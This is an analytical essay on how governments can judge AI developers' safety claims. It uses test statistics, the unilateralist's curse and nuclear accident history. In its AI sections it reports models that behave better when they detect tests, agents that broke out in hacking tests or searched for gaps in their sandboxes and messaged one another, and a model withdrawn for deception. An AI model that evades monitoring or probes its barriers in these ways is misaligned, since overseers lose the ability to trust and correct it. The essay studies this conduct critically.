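Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) may be the closest thing to a published safety case for current models. One of its eight claims about misalignment is that severe and pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is therefore relying mainly on the misalignment not existing. Part of its evidence for that is how its models behave in tests, so the argument depends on the quality of those tests.

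### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials of an agent and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. So the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, but can't rule out any rate lower than that. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

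A rate of 0.1 per cent would still produce 1,000 failures in a million runs. The developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. Real escapes seem rare enough that a few thousand trials could miss them. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found about one break-in for every 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a developer that ran 3,000 trials would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing none.

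The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If each scenario triggers the fault either every time or never, the developer has only 30 useful observations, and the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent.

Even a very large number of trials provides little evidence about how an agent will behave in situations unlike the tests. An agent that behaves well for an hour may not do so over a month, or when another company's agents start sending it messages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests, which should help with known kinds of failure.

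A record of past safety has a similar weakness. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of low risk, because the risk keeps rising as models improve. The rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate, so strictly speaking a developer must restart its count from zero with each new model. It might carry over some evidence if the new model closely resembled the old one, but it would have to justify that separately.

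### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Evidence from the past two years suggests that it may not. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that models covertly misbehaved less often when their reasoning showed they believed they were being tested. The International AI Safety Report, published by a large group of experts in February 2026, warned that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

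Developers can look for remarks such as "this seems like a test" in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor. However, further analysis suggested that the model could often tell when it was being tested anyway. Opus 4.8 later made more such remarks than other recent Claude models, although another of Anthropic's measures suggested the opposite.

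In a separate study of how its models behave in audits, Anthropic drew its main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test. The researchers wrote that this was far from enough to rule out a subtler awareness of being tested.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of an alignment test could depend on whether a model can detect it. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has hidden goals its developers would reject. A model without such goals passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with them passes 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't detect the test. If a model with hidden goals never detects the test, a pass lowers the officials' estimate to under 3 per cent. If it has an even chance of detecting the test, and always passes when it does, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 13 per cent. If it always detected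 the test, a pass would give the officials no reason to lower their estimate.

None of this means that today's models are hiding dangerous goals. A model might behave better in a test, as a driver might, without planning to behave badly afterwards. Anthropic did not think test recognition had distorted its results for Opus 4.6 very much, and thezvi, usually a harsh critic, agreed but expected the problem to grow.

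Developers have partial remedies for models recognising tests. OpenAI's guidelines would have them track this recognition and set levels at which it blocks a run. Developers can also monitor models during real work, when there is no test to recognise. OpenAI says it now does this for most uses of its frontier models. Such monitoring detects a failure only after it has started, so it helps only if people can still stop the system.

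### Why the most optimistic laboratory goes first

Governments often hear about an AI system's safety from the company that wants to build it. This would be a problem even if every company were honest and unbiased. Suppose a future system carries a true risk of 20 per cent, and several developers estimate the risk independently. Their estimates are right on average but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each developer will build the system if its estimate is below 10 per cent.

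| Developers | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% |
| 5 | 8% | 58% |
| 10 | 5% | 82% |

With five developers, the lowest estimate of the risk averages about 8 per cent, and the developer that made it is the most likely to go ahead. A government that listened only to that developer would hear a sincere estimate that was less than half the true risk.

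Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement. The paper compares it to an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins and pays too much. In the paper's model, everyone is unbiased and wants what is best for all, so the problem would remain even if companies had no profits at stake and officials judged their own side accurately. Commercial pressure and national pride would make it worse.

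Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak, but his case shows how fear of a rival can persuade even a reluctant person to act first.

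They advise each party to ask what it would believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic of all, and to set a stricter standard for acting. In one version of their model, a lone party should act whenever an initiative looks worthwhile. If there are four parties, each should act only when the initiative looks better than that threshold by the size of a typical error. In the example of the five developers, to bring the chance that anyone builds back down to 16 per cent, each would have to build only if its estimate were below about 2 per cent, instead of 10.

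A government can more simply ask all its developers about the same system and give most weight to the middle of their answers. How far it should discount the most optimistic answer depends on why the answers differ. In the example, the 8 per cent estimate is low purely by chance, so the government should ignore it and use 20 per cent. But a laboratory might also give a low figure because its safety work really is better. If half of the variation in the estimates came from real differences in safety and half from error, the best guess for a laboratory that reported 8 per cent would be about 14 per cent.

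Developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If half of the variation came from mistakes they all shared, the lowest of the five estimates would average about 12 per cent instead of 8. Comparing the estimates could not reveal a mistake that every developer had made, so the higher figure is less reassuring than it seems. To find such mistakes, a government would need advice from people outside the industry, preferably including foreign scientists.

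The same reasoning applies between countries. A national law can settle the matter among a country's own laboratories, but Bostrom and colleagues note that without international law, the nation with the most favourable view of an initiative will be the most likely to allow it. If Washington and Beijing looked at similar evidence and one thought AI far safer than the other did, the more confident government should treat the disagreement as a reason for doubt.

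Progress often depends on people who act when others disapprove, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg would never have leaked the truth about the Vietnam War if he had deferred to everyone else with access to the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centres its case against their principle on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a bias towards it did them good. But neither the United States nor China is currently discouraging its companies from building more capable AI. A failed attempt to control AI might also be harder to undo than most of the decisions that made mavericks famous.

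### Is alignment tractable?

Whether a government should expect its developers to succeed depends on how hard AI is to control. The best evidence for confidence comes from recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. According to Anthropic, the model scored better than any other so far on the company's automated audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated situations, and was much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. If this is right, a more capable model can also be better behaved.

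Some researchers see deeper reasons for optimism. In a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far more influence over an AI system than parents or governments have over people. Developers can see and change every number inside the system, reward exactly the behaviour they want and repeat an experiment as often as they like. AI may also do much of the remaining alignment research. Anthropic presented its own automated alignment researchers in August 2026, and if such systems work well, progress on alignment could speed up along with progress on everything else. Somebody would still have to check their results, which is hardest when the question is whether AI can be trusted.

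Optimists can also argue that alignment need not be perfect. Sandboxes (closed environments for running AI), monitoring and the ability to shut a system down could together prevent a catastrophe even if a model sometimes misbehaved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to give very capable AI systems goals that nobody intended. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive a failure to align an AI system more capable than humanity. Developers would therefore have to practise on systems too weak to escape, then succeed at the first attempt on one that could escape. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares take little reassurance from good results with today's models.

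Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but this does not rule out finding one. OpenAI's leaders argue that alignment alone might not be enough, because even a system built to act as people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from present systems will carry over to much stronger ones. Recent experience suggests that these lessons may not carry over reliably even from one model to the next. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to improve on. The company's tests caught this, which supports the optimists, but a steady trend towards better alignment would have supported them more.

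A government can decide how confident to be without settling the dispute. Suppose an official gives each side an even chance of being right, and thinks her country's developers would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control if alignment is tractable and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. Her overall confidence should then be 55 per cent. In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical case, the United States was 90 per cent sure of control. She could share that confidence only if she were certain that the optimists are right. The published evidence does not justify certainty on either side, and undermining confidence takes much less doubt than establishing that failure is likely.

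### Which conditions developers meet

An official who wanted better grounds for confidence could start by asking how much outsiders have seen. METR (2026) had remote access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and studied whether the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version. METR's study is better than no outside check, but it cannot support Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment is low, because it did not try to assess the model's alignment. The August risk report also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not an outside review.

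Access has been better in other cases. Anthropic published an independent review by METR alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger from the company's models. Since then, outside evaluators have started working inside Anthropic, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to examine whether one of its systems could escape human control. Outside access therefore exists in both countries, but the developers largely decide who gets it and for how long.

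Developers should also say in advance what result would make them stop. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and its leaders can reject their safety group's advice.

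OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would set shared thresholds for the whole industry, the first of which concerns whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. It would measure capability using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. Developers have therefore stated some criteria for failure, but outsiders could apply few of them.

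A record of correct predictions would help a government judge whom to believe. Anthropic's record so far is short and hard to score. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues called the risk that misbehaviour by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still relied on a rating of "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low", because the incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain.

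The incidents did not prove the earlier rating wrong, since it was about catastrophes and none occurred. Anthropic also deserves some credit for changing its mind in public. But a rating without a number is hard to check, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to test it. Developers could instead predict smaller events, such as how many times their agents will reach the internet without permission in the next three months. A company that got such forecasts right for a year would earn some trust, at least about systems like the ones it already runs. None of the leading developers has published such a record.

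Someone who does not profit from a system should also be able to stop it. At OpenAI, company executives hold the veto over training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, but it would belong to the industry. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and its head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that "no company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone". Chinese regulators can already block a public release, though they have mostly tested for political and social risks.

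Finally, a state has to trust every frontier developer on its territory. If five companies each had an independent 98 per cent chance of keeping control, the country would have only about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a failure.

A narrower kind of trust is easier to justify. A government could reasonably rely on a developer to run one of today's models without internet access, with few tools and with staff ready to shut it down, provided that outsiders had tried and failed to break the barriers. The developer's safety case would cover only the model and use it described. The developer would need a new safety case before giving the model wider access or replacing it with a more capable one.

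## How did nuclear states judge their own safety and their rivals'?

Nuclear weapons offer the longest record of governments trusting their own experts with a dangerous technology. American leaders were told that an accidental nuclear explosion was almost impossible, while engineers in the country's own laboratories kept finding ways it could happen. Many American experts also thought newer nuclear states were too careless to own such weapons, but the United States still helped some other countries make their weapons safer. When it withheld help, it did so mostly for fear of giving away secrets.

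### What American leaders were told

As a safeguard, crews kept the nuclear material in early American bombs apart from the explosives until they armed the bomb. In the late 1950s the military began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material built in. These were ready for use at once, but a plane crash or fire could now involve a complete bomb.

In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that safety controls had made an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". That August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of one "approaches zero". Both statements appear in official papers collected in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

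Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and safety systems, were more guarded. In a 1959 study they put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error. They wrote that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the military wanted its weapons ready to use. They also feared that an accident might look like the start of a nuclear war.

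### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of nearly four megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a once-secret Sandia review that describes what happened to the first bomb:

1. The break-up twisted the bomb bay and pulled out a safety pin, which the crew would normally have removed with a cord from the cockpit. This armed a generator inside the bomb.
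2. As the bomb fell away from the plane, a cable came loose and the generator began to supply power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the bomb's batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch in its nose sent the signal to fire.
5. The bomb did not explode, because the crew had never moved the ready-safe switch from "safe".

In a Sandia training film, an engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say a single switch prevented a nuclear detonation. According to the film, switches of this kind had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents.

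The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery and the bomb did not come close to exploding. But the National Security Archive reports that the impact turned the indicator on its safety switch to "armed". The impact also broke the switch's contacts, which the bomb needed to fire.

In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, reviewed a popular account of the 1961 accident, correcting several errors but agreeing with its main claim. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarises his memo. One of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". Jones thought a short circuit during a break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb.

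Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation*, calls this hysteria. He points out that before the switch could turn, two crew members had to send the bomb power at a particular voltage for a set time. The switch was therefore a better barrier than Jones's description suggests. But in the 30 or so other incidents, switches had operated without the crews intending it, so these requirements did not always protect a bomb. Jones was also a specialist writing for colleagues, with no obvious reason to make his own laboratory's work sound worse than it was.

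### How slowly the government learned

After Goldsboro, the Air Force went on flying armed bombers round the clock. In 1966 one collided with a tanker plane over Spain and scattered plutonium near the village of Palomares. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that the flights stopped only in January 1968, seven years after Goldsboro, when another bomber crashed in Greenland.

After these accidents, officials required that the risk of an accidental detonation anywhere in the arsenal be no more than one in a million a year. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they could not show the weapons met this standard. For some kinds of accident, they could not even calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that, because no accidental detonation had happened, they could commission more studies and wait for better weapons.

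That was poor reasoning, because by the rule of three, 30 years without an accidental detonation rule out only an annual risk above about 10 per cent, which is 100,000 times the standard. The true risk was surely far lower, but officials could know this only from engineering evidence, which the engineers had just told them was incomplete. Sandia listed four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979, and the arsenal became safer, but a Sandia history published in 1987 still listed concerns about all four.

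The journalist Eric Schlosser spent six years gathering such records for his 2013 book *Command and Control*. The Pentagon's public list contains 32 nuclear weapons accidents, which is much too low according to an interview excerpted in *It's... dumb luck that we haven't had an accidental nuclear detonation*. Schlosser found thousands of smaller incidents, according to *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

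The book centres on an accident in 1980, when a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool down the silo of a Titan II missile. The tool pierced the missile, which leaked fuel and later exploded, though its warhead did not. The United States had kept these ageing missiles partly to trade away in arms talks with the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the Air Force had resisted adding safety devices to its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. In both cases, officials knew of a danger and put other goals first, which is closer to ambition than to overconfidence.

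### Can good management prevent accidents?

The American political scientist Scott Sagan used the nuclear arsenal to test two theories of accidents in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. High reliability theory holds that a well-designed and well-run organisation can operate even very hazardous technology extremely safely. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed by studying technologies such as nuclear power, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in some systems however well people run them.

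Perrow's theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small faults to combine in ways that operators did not foresee and may not understand at the time. Tight coupling means there is little slack between the parts, so trouble in one quickly reaches the next. A university is complex, but if a lecture goes wrong, the rest of the university carries on. A nuclear force that must be able to fire within minutes has much less slack.

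| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders put it first | It competes with other goals |
| Back-up systems | They make the whole more reliable | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Training | It prepares staff for emergencies | Nobody trains for what nobody has imagined |
| Learning from accidents | Organisations correct their mistakes | Blame and false reports get in the way |

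Sagan's research on the American bombers over Thule, in Greenland, illustrates the disagreement about back-up systems. The United States had a radar station there to warn of a Soviet attack, and kept a B-52 flying nearby so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviets had destroyed it. The patrol was meant to prevent a false alarm, but it could also cause one. In 1968, a B-52 on this patrol crashed with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded and destroyed the station, headquarters would have lost both the station and its back-up, and might have concluded that a war had begun.

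If high reliability theory is right, a well-organised state can justifiably trust itself, and it may fairly claim to be safer than a badly organised rival. Under normal accident theory, good organisation reduces the risk but does not remove it. A state could then be right that its rival is more dangerous, but its own skill would not be a reason to stop worrying.

Sagan found that the American arsenal fitted Perrow's description, though he had expected it to support the optimists because no accidental war had occurred. He concluded that people who think states can manage nuclear weapons safely forever should have to prove it, without citing "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

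A defender of high reliability theory can answer that no weapon has exploded by accident since Sagan wrote either, and that at Goldsboro the last safeguard held. American engineers also learned from their mistakes. Wellerstein, a historian who takes the accident very seriously, says today's American weapons are much safer than the Mark 39. Normal accident theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute every year without a disaster to luck. These are good reasons not to treat catastrophe as certain, but they do not justify the official's claim in 1958, less than three years before Goldsboro, that the probability approached zero. The safety devices on the weapons he was describing later turned out to be inadequate.

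### Soviet accidents and false alarms

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought the Soviets were less careful than the Americans about preventing nuclear accidents, but he did not think his own side was safe. In January 1963 he told a meeting of US officials that the country was spending millions of dollars to prevent an accidental missile launch but could not rule one out. He said a nuclear explosion in North Carolina had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". He also thought the Soviets were probably spending less on the problem.

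McNamara could not have known much about Soviet safety, because Moscow hid its accidents. In October 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad during preparations for a test and killed many engineers and soldiers, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces. The Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash and did not tell the public the truth until 1989. The United States also kept documents about the Goldsboro accident classified for decades, but it was harder to hide that a bomber had crashed in North Carolina.

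Better-known cases involve false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the message had not reached the crews, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

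American warning systems made similar mistakes. In November 1979 computers at the air defence headquarters treated a training tape as a real attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced another false warning of a massive Soviet launch. Borrie quotes an expert who says the little that is known about Soviet weapons largely confirms the American pattern.

Even a complete list would not show which country was more careful. The Soviet Union may have built cruder safety devices, but it is not known to have kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air round the clock, as the United States did. Bombs in a guarded store are safer than bombs with better safety devices on planes that might crash.

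### Whom do experts trust with the bomb?

Western experts were often more forgiving of the Soviet Union than of countries that acquired nuclear weapons later. In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied American weapons scientists, restates an argument he first made in 1999. He says American politicians and experts divided the world into "we", who could be trusted with nuclear weapons, and "they", who could not, and that both liberals and conservatives treated this as common sense.

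India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said a Pakistani test would put the world "on the edge of nuclear warfare". David Albright, who ran a liberal research institute, doubted that the two countries could keep a conventional war from accidentally becoming nuclear.

Gusterson applies each of the experts' arguments to the United States. One was that leaders in neighbouring India and Pakistan would have only minutes to respond to a missile, whereas American and Soviet leaders had half an hour. He answers that half an hour applied only to missiles fired from one homeland at the other. Submarines near an enemy's coast could strike much sooner, as could the Jupiter missiles that the United States once stationed close to the Soviet Union. Another argument was that poorer countries lack the technical skill to keep their weapons safe, which Gusterson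 answers by citing the American record of accidents.

His examples resemble the attribution error described earlier, in which people blame a rival's failures on its character and their own on circumstances. Inkstick's *Oriental Is for Rugs, Not for Foreign Policy* extends his argument to how Americans talk about China, and adds that offending potential partners is a poor way to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

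The nuclear accidents in North Carolina and Arkansas do not prove that weapons elsewhere were safer. Gusterson shows that the experts applied an unfair test, but some of them could still have been right about particular countries. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors studied an unfinished Iraqi bomb design, and one of them said he would not want to be nearby if such a bomb fell off a desk. Sagan cited this case when he argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would make accidents more likely. He thought new nuclear states might have less money for safety devices, build in secret without outside criticism, and hand control to the armed forces. He had also spent years documenting his own country's failures, so it would be unfair to accuse him of excusing them.

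The evidence on India and Pakistan was mixed. Rajaraman, Ramana and Mian (2002), three physicists from the region, wrote that neither country was known to have put nuclear warheads on its missiles or bombers. Both were more cautious in this respect than the United States, which kept complete weapons on alert. But the physicists also cited Bruce Riedel, a former White House official, who said Pakistan had been preparing its arsenal for possible deployment during the 1999 fighting around Kargil, in Kashmir. A country that keeps its weapons disassembled in peacetime may still assemble them hurriedly in a crisis, when its crews have had little practice and an accident would be most dangerous.

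### India, Pakistan and a stray missile

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a cruise missile, widely identified as a BrahMos, into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead. It flew more than 100 kilometres past the border and damaged property near Mian Channu, but killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which did not happen.

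India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, assured parliament that the missile system was "very reliable and safe". In August the air force, which by then attributed the launch mainly to human error, dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. Even if the officers were at fault, high reliability theorists and normal accident theorists would both ask why a few people's mistakes during maintenance were enough to launch a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour.

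Seven months after India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, President Biden told Democratic donors that Pakistan might be "one of the most dangerous nations in the world" and had "nuclear weapons without any cohesion". Pakistan summoned the American ambassador. Its foreign minister, Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, said Pakistan met every international standard for nuclear safety and, citing the missile accident, that questions about safety should be put to India. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif called Pakistan's command system foolproof. Within days the State Department said it was confident that Pakistan could secure its weapons.

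Bhutto Zardari was right about India's accident, but the accident was not evidence that Pakistan's weapons were safe. Biden's remark was weak evidence that they were unsafe. He seemed to be talking about Pakistan's divided politics, he cited no fault in its safeguards, and his own officials contradicted him almost immediately. Neither man mentioned failures in his own country's arsenal.

India and Pakistan both describe controls that sound reassuring. India says only a council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and experts believe it has kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. A dedicated organisation, the Strategic Plans Division, has been in charge of Pakistan's arsenal since about 2000, and Pakistan says it screens the people who handle the weapons and uses coded locks. Outsiders can check very little of this. India also finds it harder to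 keep warheads and missiles apart as it sends missile submarines to sea, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads.

### Locks that one rival described to another

In late 1960, American visitors to allied air bases in Europe saw foreign planes loaded with American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded only by a young American soldier with a rifle. To secure such weapons, American laboratories developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO forces.

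A permissive action link stops a thief, an ally or a rogue officer from setting off a bomb, whereas the safety switch at Goldsboro was there to stop the bomb from going off by accident.

The administration then decided to talk about the locks openly. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech at a conference in Michigan. He and his colleagues hoped that the Soviet Union would copy the idea, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. The Soviets later had locks of their own. It is uncertain whether the speech influenced them, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control their generals.

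McNamara expressed his doubts about Soviet spending on safety only a month after that speech. His belief that the Americans were ahead gave them a reason to share what they knew. This fits the earlier calculation, in which even a government that trusted its own developers would want to make its rival's system safer. In 1971 the two countries also promised to maintain and improve their own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other if an accident might start a war. The agreement required no inspections. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, cite this kind of nuclear cooperation as evidence that rivals can work together on safety even in a field central to their rivalry.

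### When the United States held back

In the early 1990s the United States declined to share permissive action links with China, because officials feared that China would learn too much about American weapons. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists might steal a Pakistani bomb. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles, detectors and training.

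American officials also debated offering Pakistan the locks. Many government experts were in favour, but others raised the same worry about secrets as with China, and the administration decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapons. They also did not want Americans to learn where the weapons were, so the United States could not fully check how Pakistan used the equipment it received. Pakistan says it then developed its own locks.

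Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer* compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safeguards with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple safeguard by describing it, as McNaughton did. A complex one requires practical knowledge that engineers gain by working on the device and cannot easily write down. Engineers from both countries then have to work together, which exposes more secrets, so they must already have some trust in each other.

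Russia after the Cold War is Ding's main example of help with complex technology. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other and running joint experiments, and the United States supplied sensors, containers and railcars to protect Russian nuclear material. American and Chinese weapons scientists also met in the 1990s, but those contacts collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Ding's four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust among engineers from the effect of better relations between governments. Russia was weak and friendly when the United States helped it, and that may have made both the visits and the assistance possible.

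National confidence is not the best explanation for a refusal in any of these cases. American officials who opposed sharing the locks were afraid of losing secrets, and Pakistan was afraid of losing control of its weapons. The American officials did not claim that Chinese or Pakistani weapons were already safe enough, and they did not need to claim that American ones were. Confidence did more damage at home, by helping officials put off repairs to their own arsenal.

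Nuclear contacts between the United States and China have since shrunk again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit, says rivalry has derailed official work on nuclear security, ten years after the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Experts from both sides still met there in July 2026. NTI has also spent about five years urging every nuclear-armed state to commission an independent review of its own weapons' safety, and has discussed the idea with Chinese experts. Such a review could correct a state's overconfidence without revealing anything to a rival, though the rival would have to accept the results without being able to check them.

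### How far AI resembles the bomb

The absence of past disasters reassured the Pentagon officials of the 1970s, but it was a weak reason for confidence and would be just as weak for AI. AI developers also face a conflict similar to the one between safety and readiness in nuclear forces, because an agent with more tools and fewer restrictions is more useful and can do more harm.

Some recent failures fit Perrow's theory well. OpenAI's agents, for example, left one another messages in a software store, a use that nobody had planned for. But OpenAI's system had more of what Perrow calls slack than a missile force on alert does. Staff had weeks to act on the first warnings, and better management could have stopped the agents sooner, as high reliability theory would predict.

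The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest when the AI system itself causes the trouble. OpenAI's agents searched for gaps in their barriers, which a falling bomb does not do. Sandia's engineers could also list every step between a Mark 39 leaving the plane and exploding, and put a stronger switch where it mattered. Nobody can yet list the steps in an AI model's decisions this way. Confidence in controlling advanced AI is therefore harder to justify than confidence in the safety of bombs, about which officials were often wrong.

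Keeping the parts separate, which protected early American bombs, would not help much with AI either. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while it sits in storage, but a company has to run an AI model to test it or earn money from it.

A permissive action link for AI would be a lock that controls who can run a model. Rivals could describe such locks to each other without revealing much, and the locks would make stolen models harder to use. But a lock would not stop a model from misbehaving while authorised staff are running it. Preventing that requires alignment, which is much closer to Ding's complex technologies. Alignment methods can also make a model more useful, so a government that shared them might strengthen its rival in a way that McNaughton's speech did not.

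## Do accidents at home correct national overconfidence?

Accidents at home have corrected national confidence in nuclear power, though often late and only in part. Accidents abroad corrected it less, because experts found reasons to think their own country's reactors were different. The AI incidents of 2026 seem to have shaken American developers more than the White House. Chinese regulators treated the incidents as a warning, while state media presented them as an American failing.

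### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and turned off the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The steel and concrete containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the equipment had been good enough and that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major one. The word "mindset" came up repeatedly in the testimony. After years in which reactors had not visibly hurt any member of the public, the commission wrote, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Engineers had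 carefully studied large failures, such as a break in a huge pipe, but neglected smaller faults that operators would have to handle. The industry and its regulator had also come to equate following the rules with being safe, as some Chinese AI companies reportedly do now.

Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had studied a similar accident in which operators wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He wrote that luck had prevented something worse and urged his company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The United States had a free press and an independent regulator, but the lesson of a small accident still did not reach the operators who needed it.

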